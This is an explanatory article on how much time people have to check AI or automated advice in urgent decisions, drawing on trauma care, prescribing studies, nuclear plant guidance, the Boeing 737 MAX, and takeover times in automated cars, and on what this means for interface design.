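# Time budgets for human checking of AI outputs in time-critical decisions, and how they shape interface design

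## What a time budget for checking is

Many AI systems advise a person who then has to act, such as a physician, a driver or a control room operator. That person is also the safeguard against bad advice, and needs time to check it. The *time budget* is the time from when an AI output or request reaches a person to the last moment at which their response can still help. The *required time* is the time the person needs to notice the output, understand it, check it, decide and act. When the required time is longer than the time budget, the person can respond in time only by skipping something, and checking is the easiest step to skip.

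### Thirty seconds to judge a transfusion

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built simulated cases for clinicians trained in trauma care, some with an AI display that advised for or against giving blood to an injured child. The example below uses their timing and display, but the patient and the second-by-second timeline after the advice appears are invented.

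At second 0, a paramedic starts the handover for a nine-year-old boy hit by a car. The physician in charge listens from the foot of the bed while a screen displays the facts as people say them. A nurse reads out a fast pulse and a blood pressure lower than it was in the ambulance, and the screen colours both. Another doctor checks the boy's airway, breathing, circulation and mental state, then examines the rest of him from head to toe and reports a tender abdomen. At second 91 the spoken report ends, a recommendation for a transfusion appears on the screen, and a clock shows 30 seconds left.

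The physician sees the line at second 93 and has read it by 96. She checks the earlier blood pressure readings and asks the examining doctor whether the abdomen is swelling. He or she answers at second 110. The physician decides at 113, and by 118 she has told someone to call the blood bank. Her time budget was 30 seconds, and her required time was 27. A question from a colleague would have used up the three-second margin, and a less experienced physician might have needed the full 30 seconds or more.

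Between seconds 96 and 110 she carried out *verification*, or checking, which means comparing an AI output with evidence that could show it to be wrong. A fast pulse fits heavy bleeding, but it also fits pain and fear, so a glance at the pulse alone would hardly have tested the advice. A steady blood pressure and a soft abdomen would have counted against it. The origin of the evidence also matters, because if the software has recorded a finding wrongly, the screen and the recommendation will match and both will be wrong. The physician can then discover the error only from the boy himself or from the colleague who examined him.

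The screen she looked at showed only some of the available information. *Fidelity of evidence* is how much of the information that bears on the decision the display preserves. Mastrianni and colleagues kept their display simple because the physicians they interviewed wanted something they could read in a chaotic room. It showed abnormal findings with their severity, colours for vital signs that had changed, and only the injured body regions that mattered to the decision. This lowers the *reading cost*, the time a person needs to take in a piece of displayed evidence, but it can also lower fidelity. One surgical resident in the study worried that such a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information".

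### Reacting, approving and checking

A hospital's log might record the whole episode as one accepted recommendation, and the entry would be the same if the physician had pressed "yes" at second 94. The entry doesn't distinguish between reacting, approving and checking. Reacting to an alert means noticing it and turning towards it, as a driver does when grabbing the wheel at a warning tone. Approving a recommendation means consenting to it, with a word or a tap. Checking a recommendation means comparing it with evidence. A person can react quickly and approve sincerely without learning anything about whether the advice is right. Checking usually takes the longest, but it is the only one of the three that can catch an AI error, except by luck.

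People can approve a system's advice without checking it, as an experiment on prescribing shows. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs on a simulated system whose safety alerts were sometimes wrong. The system included a standard drug reference with the information students needed to detect the errors. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), found that students who did not open the relevant page obeyed more false alarms. Yet among those who did open a page contradicting a false alarm, 45.9% obeyed the alarm anyway, so opening a page does not show that a student compared it with the alert. When the alerts were wrong, students who resisted the false alarms had also spent more of their task time in the reference: 29.7%,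 against 23.6% for those who obeyed. The students chose how long to read, so part of that gap may reflect who was careful to begin with.

Checks of this kind take minutes. The median student needed 2 minutes 45 seconds for a scenario with three drugs and 5 minutes 25 seconds for one with eight, including the time spent prescribing. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a tool that helps people find doubtful statements in a language model's long answers. One check, from choosing what to do to saving the verdict, took 2.65 minutes on average with the tool and 3.52 without it. The length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on scientific research, links evaluation time to the novelty of the claim, the available evidence, the evaluator's expertise and the consequences of relying on the claim. A one-line recommendation to transfuse takes three seconds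 to read but might take an hour to examine properly. The physician in the example needed only 14 seconds because she knew which two facts would count against the recommendation and had both readily available.

People are also poor judges of how well they check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of clinicians who worked through difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. They became more confident and found the work easier, even when they had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Users' reports that they feel able to oversee a system are therefore weak evidence that they can.

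### Seconds, minutes and hours

Time budgets vary widely between settings. A self-driving car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle may issue a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must resume control. The driver then has only seconds, so checking means little more than looking at the road.

Time budgets in emergency medicine are mostly measured in minutes. The experimenters in the transfusion case set the 30-second limit to create pressure, and real trauma rooms have no such limit. *Every Minute Counts* (Meyer, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) timed the treatment of 680 severely bleeding patients, nearly all adults, at 12 North American trauma centres. The median time was 9 minutes from arrival to the call for blood, and 8 minutes from the call to the first delivery at the bedside.

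A screening mammogram from a woman without symptoms can usually wait hours for a second look, but radiologists' working time is limited, and a radiologist with a full list may give the scan very little of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants in which AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44%.

Regulators distinguish urgent from unhurried advice but have not set a time limit that separates them. In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) sets out when advisory software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Software that suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain can meet this condition. The same software for acute back pain after an injury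 does not, and neither does software that predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. That event could come in the first ten minutes, so the clinician may not have a full day to check the prediction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency still does not say when a decision counts as time-critical. A fixed number of minutes would not settle the question, because ten minutes is plenty for repeating a blood pressure measurement but far too little for reading the research behind a treatment.

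### Why more time is not always better

Allowing more time to check AI advice can delay treatment, which is dangerous for a bleeding patient. After adjusting for how badly patients were hurt, Meyer and colleagues found that each extra minute between the call for blood and its arrival was associated with 5% higher odds of death within 24 hours and within 30 days. In their group, 14.7% of patients died within 24 hours. Taken at face value, a 5% rise in the odds would raise that to about 15.3%, or six more deaths per thousand patients for each minute of delay. A half-minute check that delayed the blood would then lead to about three more deaths per thousand, so to be worthwhile it would have to prevent more than three by catching wrong advice.

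The calculation depends on the 5% figure, which is uncertain, although delay almost certainly harms bleeding patients. The figure applies to the wait for delivery, but a physician would do her checking before the call. For that earlier interval, the adjusted association with death within 24 hours was weaker, about 3% per minute, and could be due to chance. The 5% estimate also comes from observational data. *Time to early resuscitative intervention association with mortality* compared 1,504 matched trauma patients and found 2% higher odds of death within 30 days per minute of delay. Unadjusted figures can even point the other way, because staff give blood first to the patients who are bleeding most. In *Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival*, 54.5% of patients who received blood within 15 minutes died, compared with 23.7% of those who waited over an hour.

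Waiting also gives the team time to gather more findings. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that a recommendation made early in a resuscitation can still change what the team does, but it is based on less information and so is more likely to be wrong.

The budget also depends on which mistake the person is trying to catch. If the software wrongly advises a transfusion, the physician can call for blood, keep checking during the minutes it takes to arrive, and cancel before the first unit goes in. If the software wrongly advises against one, the boy keeps bleeding while she checks. Both kinds of error also occur without AI. According to the same study, patients often receive blood they do not need, or die of blood loss before they receive any.

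### Automation bias and its two forms

Having enough time to check an AI's output does not guarantee that a person will check it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to fail to act without one, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which a person follows wrong advice, as the physician would if she transfused a boy despite his steady blood pressure and soft abdomen. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a patient's blood pressure falls, no alert appears, and nobody calls for blood.

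*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured both with conventional automation rather than AI. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. A gauge that went into its red zone stayed there for ten seconds if nobody responded, so students had only seconds to check. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Knowing that the aid made mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check the gauges. Students with the aid still did better overall,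 responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues found the same pair of errors. Students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 78% when the software was running but failed to warn them. Automation bias accounts for the difference of 29 percentage points, and the other 49% is ordinary lack of knowledge. False alarms led students to withhold a safe drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without alerts. That 64% is an example of an *overreliance rate*, the share of wrong or inferior AI outputs that a person accepts.

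*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that automation complacency, a failure to monitor a system closely enough that is closely related to automation bias, affects experts as well as novices and does not disappear with simple practice. For AI in particular, Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy, though he rates the evidence of harm as coming from single or design-limited studies. Time pressure probably worsens automation bias, but not in a simple way. The FDA holds that the bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. In an experiment with pathology images, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make the bias significantly more frequent, though it seemed to make its effects more severe.

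*Anchoring*, which is easy to confuse with automation bias, means staying too close to the first answer one saw or gave. That answer may be the software's or the person's own. A physician who reads "transfuse" before examining the boy may anchor on the software's answer. If she has instead decided at second 40 that he needs no blood, she may anchor on that decision and dismiss a correct recommendation at second 91.

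*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that whether an interface invites acceptance or supports independent checking is a design choice. To choose well, a designer has to calculate the time budget for the decision and then measure how long users, including the slower ones, take to check the system's advice. If they cannot finish in time, the designer can make the evidence on the screen quicker to read or have it arrive earlier. If neither is enough, the system has to rely on its *fallback*, the action it takes when no human responds in time, such as stopping the car.

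## Calculating the time available and the time needed

A designer can find the time budget by subtraction. The starting figure is the time until harm occurs if nobody does anything, counted from the moment a sensor could first pick up the problem. The designer then subtracts the time the system spends sensing and computing, any delay in sending or displaying the result, and the head start that the action needs, because a car doesn't stop the instant its driver brakes. The remainder belongs to the person:

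time budget = time until harm − sensing and computing − transmission and display − head start for the action

In an invented example, an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when an obstacle comes within range of its sensors, 300 metres ahead. At a steady speed, the car would hit it in 10 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 75 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the driver must start braking within the first 225 metres, which the car covers in 7.5 seconds. The software takes half a second to detect the obstacle and then displays a warning immediately, which leaves the driver 7 seconds to start braking.

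It is easy to subtract too much time for braking. The car takes 5 seconds to stop, but the designer should subtract only 2.5, because the car would have covered the same 75 metres in that time without braking. To avoid counting the action twice, the designer should include the driver's foot movement only in the required time and the car's deceleration only in the head start.

Some harms, such as blood loss, have no sharp deadline. The "last moment" to act is then partly a matter of judgement, and it may make more sense to estimate how much harm delay adds than to set a cut-off.

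### Where the required time goes

The time needed includes noticing, understanding, checking, deciding and acting. In the transfusion example, the physician spent 2 of the 27 seconds noticing and 14 checking. A driver who needs 4 seconds might spend 0.5 seconds noticing the warning, 1 second understanding it, 1.5 seconds checking the road and mirrors, 0.5 seconds deciding and 0.5 seconds moving a foot to the brake.

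Dividing the time this way is useful because a design change usually shortens only one part. A louder alarm would help the physician notice sooner but wouldn't shorten the other 25 seconds. A clearer display of earlier blood pressure readings would shorten the checking, which took most of her time.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, point out that when researchers measure how long drivers take to resume control, some stop timing when drivers put their hands back on the wheel, and others when drivers first steer or brake deliberately. The time drivers take to get physically ready, with their hands on the wheel, hardly changes between situations, probably because it is close to a reflex. A designer who used it as the time needed would leave out most of the time drivers spend thinking.

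Adding up the times of separately measured steps gives only a rough total. People overlap steps, as when a driver moves a foot towards the brake while still looking in the mirror. They also repeat steps after a slip or an interruption, and the sum leaves out that extra time. Timing the whole sequence, including the check, is safer.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose the median driver in the car example needs 4 seconds and the budget is 7 seconds. That driver has 3 seconds to spare, but half of all drivers are slower, and some are much slower.

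Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side, since nobody can respond in less than no time but a distracted person can take very long. A common way to describe such times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the drivers' times are lognormal with a median of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the share who need more than 7 seconds is

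P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(7/4) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.12) ≈ 0.13

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. About 13% of drivers are too late. Using the mean instead of the median would not have revealed this, because the mean is only about 4.5 seconds.

Being slightly late can also have serious consequences. A driver who brakes one second after the deadline has 45 metres left instead of 75, and hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

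The designer would need a budget of about 9.1 seconds to reduce the share of late drivers to 5%, and about 12.8 seconds, more than three times the median, to reduce it to 1%. If a more accurate detector needed two extra seconds to run, the budget would fall to 5 seconds and, by the same curve, about 33% of drivers would be late. The better detector would have to prevent many errors to make up for that.

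Liang and colleagues found that the times drivers take to resume control of an automated car are typically skewed in this way, and they warn that time budgets based on the mean can leave slower drivers without time to avoid a crash. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. That would help if the prediction were good, but the buffer would have to cover the prediction's errors.

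The budget varies too. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping takes 150 metres and the budget falls from 7 seconds to 4.5. About 41% of the same drivers would then be late. Rain may also make the obstacle harder to see, which would raise the required time while the budget shrinks. In that case, a designer who treats the two as independent will underestimate how often drivers are late. The designer needs the probability that the required time exceeds the budget on the same occasion.

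The 13% are drivers who will either be late or act without checking the road and mirrors. Liang and colleagues report that shorter time budgets generally go with faster but worse takeovers, so some of these drivers would brake in time by skipping the check.

### Time-reliability curves

Nuclear engineers have made this kind of calculation since the early 1980s for control-room crews using conventional alarms and instruments. They plot a time-reliability curve, which shows the probability that a crew has still not responded at each moment after an alarm. A well-known curve in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, gives the chance that a crew has failed to diagnose a single abnormal event as 1 in 10 after ten minutes, 1 in 100 after twenty and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. These numbers came largely from expert judgement.

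The Human Cognitive Reliability model, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic published in 1984, tries to make one set of curves fit many tasks by measuring time in multiples of the median. If T½ is the median response time, the probability that a crew has not responded by time t is

P(t) = exp{ −[ (t/T½ − γ) / η ]^β }

Here γ is the earliest possible response time as a fraction of the median, η sets how far the slow tail stretches, and β sets the tail's shape. All three depend on the kind of thinking the task needs.

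| Kind of task | γ | η | β | No response yet at twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: practised until nearly automatic | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Rule: following a known procedure | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Knowledge: working out an unfamiliar problem | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the formula. To reduce non-responses to 1%, a crew doing a skill-based task needs about 2.2 times its median time, and a crew working out something new needs about 5.8 times. Checking an unexpected AI recommendation is probably closer to the second case, so a time margin that is generous for a practised reaction could be far too small.

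The model also accounts for the interface. The analyst multiplies the median by factors for experience, stress and the quality of the displays and controls. A poor interface lengthens the median by 78% and an excellent one shortens it by 22%. A designer should not take these percentages as measurements of any modern screen, but the structure is sensible, since a bad display shifts the whole curve, not just the average user's time.

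Later simulator experiments with control-room crews gave the three-way split only weak support. The revised method, known as HCR/ORE, uses a lognormal curve instead. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets out its timing terms. They are the system time window, which runs from the reactor's shutdown to the undesired end state, the delay until the crew receives a cue, the manipulation time needed to carry out the action, and the median response time. Subtracting the delay and the manipulation time from the window gives the time for thinking, and the method compares that with the median:

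P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ( ln[(window − delay − manipulation) / T½] / σ )

where σ is the log standard deviation. This is the car calculation again. With a window of 10 seconds, a delay of 0.5, 2.5 for braking, a median of 4 and σ of 0.5, the answer is 13%.

All these curves count only responses that come too late or never come, so a crew's quick but wrong response needs a separate calculation. This is a serious limitation for anyone designing AI advice, because a physician who approves a bad transfusion within three seconds would count as a success on a time-reliability curve.

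### The margin in US nuclear guidance

During a fire at a nuclear plant, operators may have to leave the control room and work valves or circuit breakers by hand. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) describes how the agency's reviewers should judge whether a plant can rely on these manual actions.

The method uses a timeline that starts at T₀, when someone or something detects the fire. Diagnosis ends at T₁ and the action ends at T₂. The action includes fetching tools, travelling and confirming that the valve or breaker has worked as intended. T₃ is the latest time at which completing the action successfully still keeps the plant safe. The plant has to show that T₂ plus a margin comes no later than T₃. The Commission counts the operator's whole action as time needed, so an analyst using this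 timeline should not also subtract it from the time available.

The guidance distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew completes it in time once in three attempts. To call it reliable, the plant must show that different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. By this standard, responding within the 7-second budget in the car example is feasible but would be hard to call reliable.

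Plants find T₂ by having a randomly chosen crew carry out the action while someone times it. The Commission gives many reasons why that will understate the time in a real fire:

- Operators may meet a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a faulty radio.
- Smoke, noise, water on the floor and fire hoses slow people down, and a breathing mask obscures their vision and makes it harder to talk.
- The people needed may be at the far end of the plant when the fire starts.
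- Crews differ in strength, memory, teamwork and how they react to fire.

The margin has to cover all of this. It should also leave time to recover from an initial slip, which makes sense for AI advice too, because the first reading of a screen may be wrong.

In 2004, after a search for usable data had found almost nothing, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked six experts how large the margin between the time available and the time needed should be. Over two meetings they arrived at a factor of two, so if a crew took 15 minutes in the demonstration, the plant should have 30 minutes before damage. The aim was high confidence in a low chance of failure, with 95% confidence in a 1% failure rate as an illustration. The Commission later dropped the planned rule. It kept the factor of two only as an example of how to reason and stressed that analysts need not use it.

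That caution is justified, because doubling the median in the car example gives 8 seconds, which still leaves about 8% of drivers late. A factor of two is enough only where people's times are fairly similar, as they may be for trained crews following a written procedure. The Commission accepts that this yes-or-no method may not work when only tens of minutes are available and the actions are complicated.

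Good timing data are still scarce. In their analysis of fire risk at a Korean plant, Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) use the definition of manual actions from NUREG-1852 and collect timing data by interviewing operators. Interviews are cheap and cover actions that nobody can rehearse on a running reactor, but they record how long operators expect to take rather than measured times.

### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

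Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to its 737 MAX airliner. MCAS is conventional flight-control automation, not AI. If a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. On 29 October 2018 in Indonesia and 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, wrong sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

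The safety case had relied on pilots to counter a false activation. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* explains that guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed one second to recognise such a problem and three more to react. An international panel examined this assumption in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Bellamy (2019), the panel said the reasoning was that the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would move a little over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The arithmetic is correct, but the panel found no studies to support the four seconds, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) quotes its finding that accidents show pilots may take "a significantly longer time".

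The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator session in late 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. It eventually concluded that pilots could react within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* lists this conclusion as one of the factors that put the failure in the "major" category, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

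The rating, which relied on an optimistic figure for human response time, affected the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains that the hazard did not seem severe enough to require backup features such as a second sensor feeding MCAS.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was easier than the real failure. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing made the stabiliser move directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause it to move. In the crashes, the sensor fault also set off a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to find the important problem among several. Boeing's test included noticing and acting but left out most of the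 work of understanding the failure.

On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to correct it about 3 seconds after it stopped. The correction therefore began about 12 seconds after the movement started, three times the assumed figure, and was only partial. MCAS could also start again 5 seconds after a pilot stopped correcting it. The crew found the switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, but the flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cut-off position about half a minute before impact. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the final six minutes, and the crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few.

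The Indonesian crew reacted repeatedly without working out the cause. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. According to ThePrint, they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS. That figure isn't directly comparable with the four seconds, which covered only the first reaction, but it shows that understanding a fault can take much longer than reacting to it, even for a crew that succeeds.

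In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated the future risk by assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considers that assumption too optimistic. Even so, the FAA estimated that unless Boeing fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of roughly 30 years. A 99% success rate isn't enough when thousands of aircraft fly every day. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

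The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond promptly. It also recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. The equivalent test for an AI adviser would time users while other alarms sound and other patients wait.

### Thirty-five seconds over New York

Investigators can also leave out the required time when they review a decision. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

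For their 2010 report on the accident, US investigators had pilots test in a simulator whether the plane could have made it back to a runway. When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately after the engines failed, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. But they knew in advance that the engines would fail and what they would do, so they needed almost no time to recognise the problem and decide how to respond. In one run, the investigators added a 35-second delay before the turn to allow for recognising the bird strike and choosing a response, and that attempt to reach LaGuardia failed. The report concluded that ditching had offered the best chance of survival.

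One run can't show how the odds fell between zero and 35 seconds, and nearly half the immediate turns also failed. But including the delay changed the question from whether the aircraft could have returned to whether a crew could have brought it back. Claims after an accident that a human overseer had time to catch an AI system's error need the same correction, because a reviewer who already knows which output was wrong doesn't have to notice or understand the problem and can skip most of the checking.

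### Budgets set by workload

So far the deadline has come from outside, from an obstacle or a falling aircraft, but a queue can also create one. If a system produces 180 cases an hour for one reviewer, the reviewer has 20 seconds for each, even if the cases are insurance claims that could safely wait until next month.

An average of 20 seconds per case, like a figure for the median driver, hides how much the time needed varies. At that average, a reviewer checks 180 cases an hour. If one case in ten needs two minutes, those 18 cases take 36 minutes and the other 162 get less than 9 seconds each. Spending longer on doubtful cases leaves less time for the others, including some that look fine but are wrong.

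Waiting in a queue can also use up the time before an external deadline, even when the reviewer has time to spare. If cases arrive at random, averaging 180 an hour, and reviews take 15 seconds on average, each case waits an average of 45 seconds before review in the simplest mathematical model of a queue. If reviews average 18 seconds, the average wait rises to 162 seconds. Waiting could then use up the whole of a two-minute budget for checking a patient-monitoring alert. The designer therefore has to count waiting time as well as review time.

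Workload budgets have the advantage that an organisation can change them by hiring a second reviewer, sending fewer cases or letting the queue grow. Hiring enough reviewers may be expensive. Checks with the U-Lens tool took 2.65 minutes on average, and at that pace 180 cases an hour would keep eight reviewers fully occupied. An organisation with only one reviewer for that workload may report that a human reviews every output, but the reviewer would have time to do little more than approve them.

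The best-known reports of such short reviews concern military targets. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an Israeli AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and *The Guardian* published their accounts the same day. Officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

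If those accounts are accurate, checking whether a target was male could catch only cases where the system had marked a woman by mistake. It could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian with a similar name or an inherited phone. More time would not have helped much unless officers had used it to look at different evidence.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. This statement describes a required procedure but gives no review times, so it doesn't directly address the 20-second claim. That claim is based on officers' recollections, not published logs.

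It is also unclear whether the number of cases forced the pace. One officer reported handling dozens of targets a day, but even sixty reviews of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. Officers described pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and the same officer felt that a human added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Reviews can be short because there are many cases, but also because the people who manage or perform them no longer expect them to change the outcome.

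## How long drivers need to take over from an automated car

Experiments with automated cars provide the best available measurements of how quickly people can take over from a machine under a deadline. At level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct mistakes without being prompted. At level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver can read or play a game until the car issues a takeover request.

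A driver who looks up from a game when asked to take over has to find out where the other cars are before choosing what to do. A physician called over from another patient likewise has to take in the situation before checking advice about it. The driving experiments show how long people need to do this and what they leave out when time is short. Taking over still differs from checking a recommendation, because the driver does not have to judge whether the request is right.

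### From the signal to the first movement

After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, look at the road, put both hands on the wheel, understand the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first control action, usually braking or steering. If there is no request, researchers measure from the critical event, such as the car ahead slowing down.

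Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), timed drivers taking over from an automated car in a BMW driving simulator. The 32 volunteers, all BMW employees, worked on a visually demanding task on a screen while the simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and a tone and an icon prompted them to take over. Half had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had 7.

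*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) summarises the average timings from that experiment. Drivers looked away from the task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and scanned the mirrors after about 3 seconds. Yet drivers in the group given 5 seconds first braked deliberately after 2.06 seconds on average, so many of them had probably started to brake before they knew what was behind them.

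### What 129 studies measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between the group means rather than between individual drivers.

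Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups, largely because the tasks had little in common. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown before it needed to take over. In another experiment, drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds.

To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, the team compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

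| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s (few studies) |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s (few studies) |
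| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s (few studies) |

A visual signal alone works badly because a driver looking elsewhere can miss it. A handheld device slows drivers mainly because they need time to move their arms. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move from the task to the driving position than to perceive and process the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead.

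Conditions that slow the average driver usually slow the slowest drivers more. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation was 0.82. In the team's statistical model, an urgent level 3 takeover takes 2.15 seconds on average, or 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device. If individual times follow the lognormal curve used earlier, with the same log standard deviation of 0.5, the slowest 5% of drivers need more than 4.3 seconds without the device and more than 5.4 seconds with it. The device therefore adds about half a second to the average and more than a second to the cutoff for the slowest 5%. The effect on the average was 1.33 seconds in the direct comparisons, so its exact size is uncertain.

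Age had no consistent effect on how long drivers needed to take over. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61 seconds, and another with no significant difference between the age groups. One explanation is that older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious, so they start to take over sooner.

Drivers probably take longer on an ordinary journey than these averages suggest. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people respond about one second faster in their second takeover than in their first. The owner of a reliable level 3 car might go months without a takeover. The averages also omit drivers who never responded.

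Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may react more slowly than they would in real danger. Liang and colleagues calculate a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars. Those drivers were probably trained testers watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

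Giving drivers more time produced the largest increase in takeover time in the table. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern across the four most common time budgets. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over when they had 3 seconds available, 2.05 seconds when they had 4, 2.69 seconds when they had 6, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7.

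Drivers do not always take over as fast as they can. If they have time to spare, they may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they are doing.

Average takeover times are shorter in experiments with short time budgets partly because of how researchers calculate them. With a 5-second budget, a driver who would otherwise have needed 6 seconds either hurries or crashes, and researchers leave drivers who never respond out of the mean. A short budget therefore removes the slowest times from the data, which lowers the average.

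Drivers tend to take over later when they are given more time, so takeover time is a poor test of whether the budget was long enough. Suppose a manufacturer gives drivers 4 seconds, measures an average takeover time of 2.05 seconds and concludes that they have almost 2 seconds to spare. With 7 seconds, similar drivers would take about a second longer to act. They might spend that second adjusting the seat, which hardly matters, or looking for a motorcycle in the next lane, which could matter a great deal. Takeover time would be the same in both cases, so the manufacturer also has to record where drivers look and how well they drive afterwards.

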